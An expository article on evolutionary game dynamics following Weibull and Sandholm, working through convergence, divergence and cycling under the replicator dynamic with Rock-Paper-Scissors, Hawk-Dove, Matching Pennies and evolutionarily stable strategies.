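# Convergence, Divergence and Cycling in Population Games: The Classifications of Weibull and Sandholm

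## Population games and the three kinds of outcome

Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when a large population plays the same game repeatedly and its members occasionally change what they do. The field began in biology in the early 1970s, when John Maynard Smith used games to explain ritualized conflict among animals. In such models a strategy is an inherited behavior, and a payoff is its contribution to survival and reproduction. Economists adopted the method in the late 1980s. They first borrowed the biological models wholesale, but after some years they went back to treating strategies as human choices, so the mix of strategies changed because individuals switched, not because some of them left more offspring.

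The Swedish economist Jörgen Weibull gathered the core of the theory in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995). He asks whether selection wipes out inferior strategies, whether behavior in the population tends toward an equilibrium, and what happens in the long run if it never settles. He starts with the growth rate of each strategy's share of the population, then works out what follows from the different ways growth rates can track payoffs.

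William Sandholm, of the University of Wisconsin, started from individual behavior. In *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2009), which MIT Press published the following year, he combines a game with a revision protocol, a rule for when and how a person switches strategy, and uses them to derive an equation for the whole population. He took this approach because he was dissatisfied with the usual defense of equilibrium, which requires players to be rational, know the game and correctly anticipate what everyone else will do. He finds the third requirement the hardest to accept, especially when there are many players. Repeated play might make such foresight unnecessary, but this has to be checked. A handbook chapter, *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), condenses the theory.

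Weibull and Sandholm differ in emphasis. Weibull also derives some of his equations from individuals who imitate one another, and Sandholm credits him and Jonas Björnerstedt with the first derivations of that kind. Neither author gives a single table of which games and rules lead to which outcome, so the classification has to come from their definitions and theorems.

### States, payoffs and equilibrium

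In a population game, the population is so large that no single member matters, and each member uses one of n strategies. The *population state* x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the share of the population using each strategy, so its entries are nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all population states is the *simplex*, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At a corner everyone uses the same strategy, and on an edge of the triangle at least one strategy is unused.

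A *population game* is a function F that gives the payoff Fᵢ(x) of each strategy i at each state x. Sandholm requires only that F be continuous. One of his recurring examples is commuting, where a strategy is a route and its payoff is minus the travel time, which depends on how many other drivers use the same stretches of road. Delays barely change until a road fills up and then rise quickly, so payoffs are not linear in the shares of drivers on each route.

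In the simplest population games, random matching pairs members of the population to play a two-player game with payoff matrix A, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j. The opponent plays j with probability xⱼ, so the expected payoff to strategy i, Fᵢ(x), is the sum of Aᵢⱼxⱼ over all j. In matrix form, F(x) = Ax. Weibull's single-population chapters cover these games. The *average payoff* in the population is the sum of xᵢFᵢ(x) over all i, and a strategy's *excess payoff* is its own payoff minus that average.

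A state x is a *Nash equilibrium* if every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff. Equivalently, no other mix y would earn more at x than x does, so (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every y. Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but a population may never reach one.

Two small games from Sandholm's chapter show the difference. A coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂ has three equilibria: everyone uses the first strategy, everyone uses the second, or 2/3 use the first and 1/3 the second. If the first share rises from 2/3 to 0.7, the first strategy earns 0.7 and the second earns 0.6, so anyone who switches for gain pushes the share up further. In his Hawk-Dove game, a model of conflict in which Hawks fight and Doves yield, Hawks earn 2x_D − x_H and Doves earn x_D. The only equilibrium is an even split. Away from it, the more common strategy earns less, so incentives push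 the population back toward the even split.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Most of the contrasts in this subject show up in one game. A win gives a payoff of w, a loss gives −l, and a tie gives 0, where w and l are positive. Each row of the table lists the payoffs to a player of one strategy.

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −l |
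| Scissors | −l | w | 0 |

At the center of the triangle, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), all three strategies earn (w − l)/3, so the center is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. If everyone plays the same strategy, the strategy that beats it would earn more. If only two strategies are in use, one beats the other and earns more. If all three are in use, their payoffs are equal only at the center.

Away from the center of the triangle, the strategy with the highest payoff changes in a cycle as the population shifts. Let w = l = 1 and suppose half the population plays Rock, three tenths Paper and two tenths Scissors. Paper's payoff is then 0.3, Rock's is −0.1 and Scissors' is −0.2. If Paper's share grows as a result, Scissors will soon have the highest payoff, and once Scissors' share has grown, Rock will.

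Sandholm calls the game *good* Rock-Paper-Scissors when w > l, *standard* when w = l and *bad* when w < l. Weibull lists the strategies in the order Rock, Scissors, Paper and uses a single parameter a, with payoffs of 2 + a for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Subtracting 1 from every payoff doesn't change how the strategies compare, and it turns his game into the one in the table with w = 1 + a and l = 1. The game is therefore good when a > 0, standard when a = 0 and bad when −1 < a < 0.

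Using the single parameter a loses little generality. Dividing all payoffs by l turns any pair (w, l) into (w/l, 1), which corresponds to a = w/l − 1. Under the replicator dynamic, in which each share grows at a percentage rate equal to its excess payoff, this division changes the speed of motion but not the paths. The bad game in Sandholm's pictures, with w = 1 and l = 2, corresponds to a = −1/2.

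### Rest points and stability

A *dynamic* here is a differential equation on the simplex. It gives each state a direction and speed of motion, and if it is smooth enough, exactly one path runs through each starting state. A *rest point*, which Weibull calls a stationary state, is a state where the speed is zero. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, an unused strategy stays unused under the replicator dynamic, so a population of Rock players keeps playing Rock, even though any one of them would gain by switching to Paper.

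Weibull illustrates the effects of a small disturbance with a point moving in a plane. The point circles the origin at a steady pace while its distance r from the origin changes at the rate kr (he writes a for k).

- If k is zero, the point stays on its circle. A nudge away from the origin is never corrected but never grows either. The origin is *Lyapunov stable*: paths that start close enough to it remain as close as one likes.
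- If k is negative, the point spirals inward. The origin is then *asymptotically stable*, meaning that nearby paths stay near it and also converge to it.
- If k is positive, the point spirals outward and the origin is unstable.

Asymptotic stability requires both Lyapunov stability and convergence from nearby states. Weibull gives an example of a flow in which every path except the one resting at the origin converges to a single point on a circle. That point is still unstable, because a path that starts just past it must travel the whole way around before returning. The *basin of attraction* of a state is the set of starting states from which paths converge to it. Stability concerns nearby starting states, and Sandholm stresses that it only partly justifies predicting equilibrium. A full justification requires global convergence, meaning convergence from every or nearly every starting state.

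These equations can rarely be solved explicitly, so proofs of stability usually use a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that moves in one direction along every path. In the spiral example, r² is such a function. It is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and changes at the rate 2kr². If k is negative, r² falls toward zero and the point converges to the origin. The method is useful because one can compute the rate of change directly from the equations without solving them, but Weibull admits that there is no recipe for finding a Lyapunov function.

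### Three ways of going around

A *closed orbit* is a path that returns to its starting state and then repeats. When k = 0 in the example above, the closed orbits are circles that fill the plane, and a disturbance permanently moves the point to a different circle. Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors behaves the same way under the replicator dynamic, except that its loops around the center are not circles.

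A *limit cycle* is a closed orbit with no other closed orbits near it. In another of Weibull's examples, the distance r from the origin grows inside the circle of radius 1 and shrinks outside it. Every path except the one resting at the origin spirals onto the circle, and (r − 1)² serves as the Lyapunov function. The circle is stable as a set even though no single state on it is stable, which is why Weibull and Sandholm both define stability for sets of states as well as for single states.

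In the third kind of outcome, the population approaches a *heteroclinic cycle* and never quite repeats its path. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) defines such a cycle as a set of rest points and the paths that connect them. Under the replicator dynamic, the three corners of the Rock-Paper-Scissors triangle are rest points, and the edges lead from all-Rock to all-Paper to all-Scissors and back to all-Rock. If this loop attracts nearby paths, a path that starts nearby in the interior approaches it and takes longer over each lap. Near the all-Rock corner, Paper is rare and grows roughly exponentially, so the wait until it becomes common depends on the logarithm of its initial share. Each lap runs closer to the edges, so that initial share is smaller and the wait is longer.

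*Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) finds that, in a related ecological model, the state moves between corners in negligible time compared with how long it stays near each one. Because these stays keep lengthening, even the time average of the state does not converge, as *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) explains for a three-strategy replicator system.

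### Convergence, divergence and cycling

*Convergence* means that a path approaches a rest point, the only kind of limit a path can have. *Divergence* means that a path moves away from an equilibrium. *Cycling* means that the population keeps returning to, or close to, states it has already passed through.

Divergence describes only where a path comes from. In the open plane, a spiral with positive k runs off to infinity, but population shares must stay between zero and one, so a population that leaves an equilibrium must end up somewhere else in the simplex. In the coordination game, it leaves (2/3, 1/3) and converges to one of the corners. Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors has no other equilibrium. Sandholm's diagrams for w = 1 and l = 2 show paths that leave the center and then cycle, toward the edges of the triangle under the replicator dynamic and toward a limit cycle inside it under four other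 dynamics. The same path therefore both diverges and cycles. With two strategies, the state moves along a line segment and cannot cycle, so every path converges. With four or more strategies, chaotic motion is also possible.

The word "divergence" has two other uses in this literature. Weibull sometimes calls any path that does not converge divergent, which would include a closed orbit around an equilibrium. He also uses the divergence of a vector field, which is the sum of the rates at which each component of the field changes in its own direction. It measures whether the flow expands or shrinks small volumes. A flow can shrink volumes and still carry nearly every path away from a rest point. For example, if du/dt = u and dv/dt = −2v, the divergence is −1 everywhere, so the flow shrinks volumes, but every path that starts with u ≠ 0 eventually moves away from the origin.

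The game alone does not always determine which outcome occurs. With two strategies, payoffs determine the direction of motion, assuming that the better strategy gains. Sandholm observes that with three strategies, payoffs still describe the incentives, but the direction also depends on how people revise their choices. In his example, standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the replicator dynamic produces closed orbits around the center, while the four other dynamics he compares it with converge to the center from every starting state.

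## Selection under the replicator equation

The replicator dynamic comes from a simple model of births and deaths. Under it, a population playing standard Rock-Paper-Scissors cycles forever. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the dynamic to game theory in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983. Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) notes that population geneticists and chemists already had the same equation for other purposes. The equation also describes people who imitate one another.

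### From births and deaths to shares

Suppose that each individual uses one strategy for life and passes it on unchanged to its offspring. Let pᵢ be the number of individuals using strategy i and p the size of the whole population. Weibull assumes that each user of strategy i has offspring at the rate β + Fᵢ(x), where β is a background birth rate that has nothing to do with the game, and that everyone dies at the same rate δ. The number of i-users then changes at the rate

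dpᵢ/dt = (β + Fᵢ(x) − δ) pᵢ.

Adding these equations over all strategies gives the growth of the whole population, dp/dt = (β + F̄(x) − δ) p, where F̄(x) is the average payoff. The share xᵢ = pᵢ/p grows at the percentage rate of pᵢ minus the percentage rate of p. The background rates β and δ cancel, which leaves the replicator dynamic:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x)).

The population has to be large, because the derivation replaces random births with their expected number. The equation tracks only the composition of the population, not its size, so a strategy can gain share while its users are dying out if the others are dying out faster.

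The ratio of two shares, xᵢ/xⱼ, grows at the percentage rate Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x), so only differences in payoff matter. Adding a constant to every entry in a column of the payoff matrix therefore doesn't change the motion, because it changes every strategy's payoff against one particular opponent by the same amount. Most of the calculations below use this to simplify the matrix.

At a rest point, all strategies in use earn the same payoff. If an absent strategy would earn more, as Paper would in a population of Rock players, the rest point is unstable, because that strategy would also beat the average at every nearby state and even a tiny share of it would grow exponentially. Every stable rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. For a similar reason, a path that starts with all strategies present can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. If it converged to any other state, some strategy would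 beat the average by at least a fixed margin from some time on, and its share would eventually exceed one, which is impossible.

Hofbauer and Sigmund's "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory" consists of these facts and two others: every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable. An equilibrium is strict if everyone uses one strategy and any other strategy would earn less. None of the converse statements holds. Weibull gives a three-strategy game in which every path from the interior converges to the state where everyone uses strategy 1, but that state is unstable. A few users of strategy 3 do well there and multiply. Strategy 2 then does well against strategy 3 and replaces it, and strategy 1 in turn replaces strategy 2, so the population returns to its original state only after a long excursion.

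### Two strategies

With two strategies, the motion depends on just two numbers. Let a₁ be the payoff advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 when the opponent plays 1, and let a₂ be the advantage of strategy 2 over strategy 1 when the opponent plays 2. In terms of the payoff matrix, a₁ = A₁₁ − A₂₁ and a₂ = A₂₂ − A₁₂. The replicator dynamic becomes

dx₁/dt = x₁x₂ (a₁x₁ − a₂x₂).

If a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs, the bracket never changes sign and one strategy takes over. If they have the same sign, the bracket is zero at x₁ = a₂/(a₁ + a₂), which is a Nash equilibrium with both strategies in use. Weibull sorts the games into four categories by these signs.

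| Signs | Example | a₁ and a₂ | Outcome when both strategies are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ < 0 < a₂ | Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 and 3 | Strategy 2 takes over |
| Both positive | Coordination | 2 and 1 | Strategy 1 takes over from above 1/3, strategy 2 from below |
| Both negative | Hawk-Dove | −1 and −2 | The share of strategy 1 converges to 2/3 |
| a₂ < 0 < a₁ | Prisoner's Dilemma, strategies renumbered | 3 and −1 | Strategy 1 takes over |

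In the Prisoner's Dilemma, strategy 1 is to cooperate and strategy 2 is to defect. Defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, even though two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Renumbering the strategies turns the last category in the table into the one that contains the Prisoner's Dilemma, so there are three distinct kinds of game.

Weibull's Hawk-Dove game is a fight over a prize worth v = 4 in which the loser of a fight bears a cost c = 6. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning, so each earns (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves earn 2 each. Hence a₁ = −1 − 0 = −1 and a₂ = 2 − 4 = −2. If x is the share of Hawks,

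dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x).

When half the population are Hawks, Hawks earn 1.5 and Doves earn 1, so the Hawk share grows. When four fifths are Hawks, Hawks earn 0 and Doves earn 0.4, so the share falls. The share settles at v/c = 2/3. Close to that value, its distance from 2/3 shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−2t/3).

Selection can lower the average payoff in this population. The average is 2 − 3x², so it falls from 2 in a population of Doves to 2/3 at the stable mix. The average payoff also falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma as the cooperators disappear.

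The coordination game from the previous section, with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, has a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. These are the Hawk-Dove values with opposite signs, so the right-hand side of the equation is the negative of the one above. The mixed equilibrium is therefore also at 2/3, and the paths are the Hawk-Dove paths run backward.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. With a gain of w from a win and a cost of l from a loss, the payoffs are

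- Rock: wx₃ − lx₂
- Paper: wx₁ − lx₃
- Scissors: wx₂ − lx₁

Weibull follows the product x₁x₂x₃, which is zero on the edges of the triangle and has its maximum, 1/27, at the center. The logarithm of the product is log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃. Under the replicator dynamic, each term changes at a rate equal to its strategy's excess payoff, Fᵢ − F̄, so the logarithm changes at the rate F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − 3F̄.

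The three payoffs add up to w − l, because the shares add up to one. In the average payoff, each pair of strategies contributes one win and one loss, so F̄ = (w − l)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). Squaring x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 shows that the last bracket equals (1 − ‖x‖²)/2, where ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Substituting,

d/dt log(x₁x₂x₃) = (w − l) − (3/2)(w − l)(1 − ‖x‖²) = ((w − l)/2)(3‖x‖² − 1).

The factor 3‖x‖² − 1 is zero at the center and positive everywhere else. The sign of w − l therefore determines the direction of drift at every other interior state, and there is no need to solve the differential equation.

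In the good game, where w > l, the product rises and every interior path moves inward to the center. In the standard game, the product stays constant and each path follows a closed curve. In the bad game, the product falls and every interior path, except the one resting at the center, moves outward toward the edges.

At the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the product of the shares is 0.03 and 3‖x‖² − 1 is 0.14. The logarithm of the product rises at the rate 0.07 when w = 2 and l = 1, and falls at that rate when w = 1 and l = 2. When w = l, the product stays at 0.03. Each share then swings between roughly 0.18 and 0.52, because a share outside that range would make the product less than 0.03 however the remainder was split between the other two.

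The linear approximation at the center confirms the result. For a small displacement z whose entries sum to zero, the average payoff does not change to first order, and the replicator dynamic reduces to dz/dt = Az/3. The eigenvalues of this linear system are

(l − w)/6 ± i(l + w)/(2√3).

The real part of each eigenvalue is the rate at which small displacements grow or shrink, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. For w = 2 and l = 1, the eigenvalues are about −0.167 ± 0.866i. A full rotation takes about 7.3 units of time, and the displacement shrinks to about 30 percent of its initial size in that time. For w = 1 and l = 2, the eigenvalues are about 0.167 ± 0.866i, and the displacement grows by a factor of about 3.4 per rotation.

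The two calculations agree near the center. There the logarithm of the product lies below its maximum by about (9/2)‖z‖², and the formula for its rate of change implies that ‖z‖ shrinks at the rate (w − l)/6. In the standard game the eigenvalues have zero real part, so they are not enough to determine whether paths close up or drift slowly. The paths close up because the product is constant along them.

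In the bad game the paths approach the heteroclinic cycle around the edges of the triangle, and the payoffs determine how fast the population slows down. Near the all-Rock corner the average payoff is close to zero, so Paper grows at the rate w and Scissors shrinks at the rate l. If the population stays there for a time T, Scissors falls by a factor of e^(lT). At the next corner, all-Paper, Scissors grows at the rate w, so recovering takes about (l/w)T. With w = 1 and l = 2, each stay lasts about twice as long as the one before. When a stay ends, it accounts for about half of all the time elapsed, so the running average of the state never settles.

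Christopher Zeeman extended this result in 1980 to versions of the game where wins and losses differ from pair to pair. Hofbauer and Sigmund state his condition using the determinant of the payoff matrix, with ties scored as zero. This determinant is the product of the three gains minus the product of the three losses. If it is positive, the interior equilibrium attracts every interior path. If it is zero, the paths around the equilibrium are closed, and if it is negative, these paths approach the heteroclinic cycle.

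### Time averages

A population that cycles forever can still match a Nash equilibrium on average. Along any path, the change in log xᵢ between time 0 and time T equals the integral of strategy i's excess payoff over that period. If the path stays away from the edges, log xᵢ stays bounded, so the average excess payoff, which is this change divided by T, tends to zero as T grows. All strategies therefore earn the same average payoff in the long run. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the long-run average state must be an interior Nash equilibrium. If there is only one, the average converges to it. Weibull credits this result to Schuster, Sigmund, Hofbauer and Wolff (1981).

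In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, each strategy's share therefore averages one third along every closed orbit, although Rock may make up half the population at a given moment. The argument requires linear payoffs and a path that stays bounded away from the edges. The second condition fails in the bad game.

### Three strategies and more

Mathematicians have catalogued all the possible phase portraits, the diagrams of all paths in the triangle, for three strategies and linear payoffs. Each edge of the triangle is a two-strategy game and falls into one of the categories above. Interior rest points solve a set of linear equations, so there may be none, one or a straight line of them. If all strategies always earn the same, every interior point is a rest point. Two portraits are the same type if a continuous, reversible deformation of the triangle carries the directed paths of one onto those of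 the other.

Zeeman found 33 types among generic games, whose phase portraits keep the same type under any small change in payoffs. The count falls to 19 if reversing every arrow does not count as a new type. Immanuel Bomze completed the catalogue by adding the non-generic games in work published from 1983 to 1995. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, put the total at 49. Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors is non-generic because its closed orbits disappear if w and l differ at all.

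No portrait in the catalogue has a limit cycle. Hofbauer proved this in 1981 using the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competition and predation. The ratios x₁/x₃ and x₂/x₃ follow the same paths as two species in those equations. Changing the speed along these paths, but not the paths themselves, gives a flow that expands area everywhere, shrinks it everywhere or preserves it. The flow maps the region inside a closed orbit onto itself, so the region's area cannot change. Closed orbits can therefore exist only when the flow preserves area, and then they occur in continuous families rather than singly.

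Limit cycles and chaos become possible with four strategies, and Hofbauer and Sigmund judged a complete classification out of reach. Chen and colleagues still describe the classification as unsolved for more than three strategies, but some results hold for any number. For example, if there is no interior Nash equilibrium, every interior path approaches the boundary, so at least one strategy's share comes arbitrarily close to zero.

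A game is *permanent* if every interior path eventually enters and remains in a region at a fixed distance from the boundary. This holds if some mix p containing every strategy earns more against each boundary rest point than that rest point earns against itself. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only boundary rest points are the corners. The even mix earns (w − l)/3 against each corner, and each corner earns 0 against itself. The good game is therefore permanent, because w > l.

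Chen and colleagues treat games with exactly one interior rest point x*. From the payoffs, they build a symmetric matrix B that shows whether x* earns more or less against a departure from x* than the departure earns against itself. If B is positive definite, x* earns more against every departure, so it is evolutionarily stable and all interior paths converge to it. If B is positive semidefinite, x* is Lyapunov stable. If B is negative definite, every interior path that doesn't start at x* goes to the boundary.

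For Rock-Paper-Scissors, B is (w − l) times a fixed positive definite matrix, so each of the three versions of the game falls into one of these cases. Most larger games do not fit these cases. When departures earn less in some directions and more in others, B is indefinite and the theorem does not determine the outcome.

Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, study four-strategy games that become zero-sum when constants are added to the columns of the payoff matrix, so that whatever one strategy gains against another, the other loses. They prove that, except in the trivial game where all payoffs are zero, all four strategies coexist if and only if the determinant of the zero-sum matrix is zero and the diagram with an arrow from each loser to the strategy that beats it contains a directed loop. Coexistence here means that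 no strategy's share comes arbitrarily close to zero along any interior path.

Adding a fourth strategy to standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1 shows how strict these conditions are. The loop is already there, but the determinant is zero only if the new strategy's payoffs against Rock, Paper and Scissors sum to exactly zero. A new strategy that gains 0.5 against Rock, loses 0.5 to Paper and ties with Scissors can coexist with them. If it gains 0.6 against Rock instead, there is no interior equilibrium and every interior path approaches the boundary.

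When the four strategies do coexist, the interior equilibria form a line segment, and Yin and colleagues prove that every other interior path is a stable periodic orbit. Each equilibrium z on the segment gives a conserved quantity, the product of the shares xᵢ raised to the powers zᵢ, just as the center of the triangle gives x₁x₂x₃. Each conserved quantity keeps a path on a closed surface shaped like a sphere, so two of them keep it where two such surfaces meet, which is in loops. An earlier proof of this kind covered one special cyclic family of these games. For conservative games more generally, researchers had mostly shown that the population keeps returning close to its earlier states, which can happen without its path closing up.

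### Two populations

Some games are played between two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers or owners and intruders. Each strategy's payoff then depends on the state of the other population. In the *standard* two-population replicator dynamic, which Taylor proposed in 1979, each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its excess payoff within its own population. Maynard Smith's *adjusted* dynamic, introduced in 1982, divides this rate by the population's average payoff and requires all payoffs to be positive.

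With one population, the division changes only the speed of motion. With two populations, the averages generally differ, so the division speeds up one population relative to the other and also changes the paths. Maynard Smith himself thought there was room for doubt about which form biologists should use.

Separating the populations can destroy stability. Let x and y be the Hawk shares in two populations that play Weibull's Hawk-Dove game against each other. The standard dynamic is

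dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x).

If the two populations start with the same share of Hawks, their shares stay equal and converge to 2/3, as in a single population. If instead x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, the first population meets relatively few Hawks, so its share of Hawks grows, while the second meets too many and its share falls. The difference widens until one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves. At (2/3, 2/3) the eigenvalues are −2/3 for equal displacements and +2/3 for opposite ones, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point.

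### Liouville's formula

The instability of mixed states in the standard dynamic is general, and the proof uses Liouville's formula, which comes from the physics of flowing liquids. As the flow carries a set of starting states along, the set's volume changes at a rate equal to the integral of the vector field's divergence over the set. If the divergence is zero everywhere, volumes never change, as with water at constant temperature and pressure. A divergence-free flow therefore cannot have an asymptotically stable state, because a whole neighborhood of such a state would converge to it and shrink in volume toward zero.

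For two strategies per population, the standard dynamic has the form

dx/dt = x(1 − x) f(y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y) g(x),

where f(y) is the payoff advantage of the first population's first strategy and g(x) is the corresponding advantage in the second population. Weibull divides both equations by x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This quantity is positive in the interior, so the division changes speeds but not paths. The rate of change of x is now f(y)/(y(1 − y)), which does not depend on x, and the rate of change of y does not depend on y. Both terms of the divergence vanish, and no interior state can be asymptotically stable.

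The argument works because nobody plays against members of their own population. It fails in a single population, where the Hawk share affects the Hawks' own payoff. After the same division, the Hawk-Dove equation becomes dx/dt = 2 − 3x, whose divergence is −3. The argument also fails at the boundary, where it would require dividing by zero, so it does not rule out stable corners.

For any finite number of strategies and populations, dividing by the product of all the shares has the same effect. The argument also applies separately to each face of the state space, the set of states that use only certain strategies, so it rules out states where only some strategies are mixed. Weibull therefore shows that, under the standard dynamic, a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. No equilibrium in which any population uses more than one strategy is asymptotically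 stable.

### Matching Pennies

Liouville's formula rules out asymptotic stability but allows Lyapunov stability, and Matching Pennies provides an example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium has both populations split evenly. If x and y are the shares showing heads, the standard dynamic is

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

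When most of the second population shows heads, heads spreads in the first population. Once heads is common there, the second population does better with tails and shifts toward it, and the first population then follows. Let V be the logarithm of x(1 − x)y(1 − y), and let s = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), which is the average payoff in the first population. The first population's motion changes V at the rate −2s, and the second population's changes it at the rate +2s. V therefore stays constant, and every interior path apart from the equilibrium is a closed orbit.

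To apply the adjusted dynamic, Weibull makes all payoffs positive by adding 1 + c to each of them, where c > 0. The addition has no effect on the equilibrium, the incentives or the standard dynamic. The average payoffs become 1 + c + s in the first population and 1 + c − s in the second. Dividing each population's motion by its own average gives

dV/dt = −2s/(1 + c + s) + 2s/(1 + c − s) = 4s²/((1 + c)² − s²).

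This is positive except where x or y equals 1/2, and a moving path crosses those lines without staying on them. V therefore rises toward its maximum at the even split, so the closed orbits become inward spirals and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Weibull plots the spirals for c = 0.1 and c = 3. At x = y = 0.75, V rises at a rate of 0.22 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, partly because a larger c slows all motion. As c grows, the paths approach the closed orbits of the standard dynamic. The background payoff canceled out of the derivation from births and deaths, but here it affects the shape of the paths. At the even split the eigenvalues still have zero real part, and the distance to equilibrium shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, much more slowly than the exponential convergence in good Rock-Paper-Scissors.

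Multiplying by the average payoffs instead of dividing by them makes V fall at the rate 4s², and the paths spiral outward from the same equilibrium. Under all three equations, a strategy gains share at the same states. The equations differ in how the speed of one population's adjustment relative to the other's changes with the state. If this relative speed were constant, with one population always adjusting twice as fast, for example, the orbits would change shape but would still close.

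Weibull distrusts predictions that rest on Lyapunov stability alone, because an arbitrarily small change to the standard replicator dynamic can make the equilibrium of Matching Pennies either attract nearby paths or repel them.

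## Mutation as an invasion test and as a term in the equation

An evolutionary process needs mutation to supply variety and selection to favor some varieties over others. Weibull studies the two separately. Evolutionary stability is a test of whether a population can resist a small group of mutants, and it involves no equation of motion. The replicator dynamic describes selection among the strategies already present and has no source of new ones. Mutation enters it only indirectly, through the requirement that a stable equilibrium recover from small disturbances.

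Other authors put mutation into the equation itself, as a steady flow of individuals from each strategy to the others. The two approaches give different results for bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, whose equilibrium fails the invasion test but becomes stable when the flow is strong enough.

### Three definitions of evolutionary stability

Suppose everyone in a large population plays the same mixed strategy x, using each strategy i with probability xᵢ. A small share ε of mutants arrives and plays y instead. A random opponent now plays the mix (1 − ε)x + εy. The incumbent x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other y, incumbents earn more than mutants whenever ε is small enough. Writing y·Ax for the payoff of mix y against mix x, the incumbents' advantage is

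(x − y)·Ax + ε (x − y)·A(y − x).

For small ε this is positive if the first term is positive, or if the first term is zero and the second is positive. Maynard Smith and George Price stated the definition in this form in 1973:

- *Best reply:* no y earns more against x than x does, so x is a Nash equilibrium.
- *Stability condition:* if some other y earns as much against x as x does, then y earns less against itself than x earns against y.

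Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund showed in 1979 that two further conditions are equivalent:

- *Uniform invasion barrier:* a single threshold share exists, the same for all mutant strategies, below which every mutant earns less than the incumbents.
- *Local superiority:* x earns more against every nearby mix y than y earns against itself, so x·Ay > y·Ay.

The proof of the uniform barrier starts with mutants on the faces of the simplex that do not contain x. Each has a positive barrier that varies continuously with the mutant, and these faces form a closed, bounded set, so the lowest barrier is positive. Every other mutant is a mix of x and one of these, so the same share of it changes the population less, and the lowest barrier holds against it too. Local superiority follows because every mix near x consists of x and a small share of one of these mutants. If x earns more than the mutant in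 that population, it also earns more than the mix.

The uniform barrier matters for finite populations because even one mutant among n individuals is a share of 1/n. If the barriers had no positive minimum, then for any population size, some mutant could invade.

The list x can describe a mixed strategy that everyone plays, or a population in which a share xᵢ always plays i. Local superiority applies under both readings, and a state that satisfies it is an *evolutionarily stable state*, or ESS. In Weibull's Hawk-Dove game, the mix with two thirds Hawks earns 3(2/3 − y)² more against a nearby state with Hawk share y than that state earns against itself. This difference is positive unless y = 2/3, so the mix is an ESS.

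An ESS does not always resist two kinds of mutant at once. If 1 percent pure Hawks and 1 percent pure Doves enter this population together, the overall Hawk share drops to 0.663. The Hawks then earn 0.01 more than the Doves and also earn more than the incumbents, although the average payoff across both mutant groups is lower than the incumbents' payoff.

*Neutral stability*, which Maynard Smith introduced in 1982, relaxes the test. Mutants may do as well as the incumbents but not better, so the strict inequality in the stability condition becomes a weak one.

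Rock-Paper-Scissors separates the two concepts. All strategies earn the same at the center of the triangle, so every mutant is a best reply to it and only the stability condition matters. The center earns (w − l)/3 against any state y, while y earns (w − l)(1 − ‖y‖²)/2 against itself. The difference is

((w − l)/6)(3‖y‖² − 1),

and the last factor is positive everywhere except at the center. The center is therefore an ESS if w > l, neutrally stable but not an ESS if w = l, and neither if w < l. In the bad game with w = 1 and l = 2, Rock players earn 0 against one another, while the even mix earns −1/3 against them.

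### Why an ESS attracts nearby paths

The difference x·Ay − y·Ay also governs motion under the replicator dynamic. To show this, Weibull uses the *relative entropy* of x with respect to y, a measure from information theory of how far apart two probability distributions are:

H(y) = Σ xᵢ log(xᵢ/yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the strategies that x uses. Because the logarithm is concave, −H(y) = Σ xᵢ log(yᵢ/xᵢ) is at most the logarithm of Σ yᵢ over those strategies, which is at most zero. H is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only at y = x.

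Now let y move under the replicator dynamic. Each log yᵢ changes at a rate equal to strategy i's excess payoff, so

dH/dt = −Σ xᵢ (Fᵢ(y) − F̄(y)) = −(x·Ay − y·Ay).

If x is an ESS, local superiority makes the right-hand side negative at every other state near x. Some level of H is low enough that all states below it lie in this region. A path that starts below that level stays below it, because H only falls. H cannot level off above zero, because its rate of decline has a positive minimum between any two positive levels. H therefore falls to zero and the path converges to x, which proves that every ESS is asymptotically stable. If x is only neutrally stable, H never rises near x, so x is Lyapunov stable.

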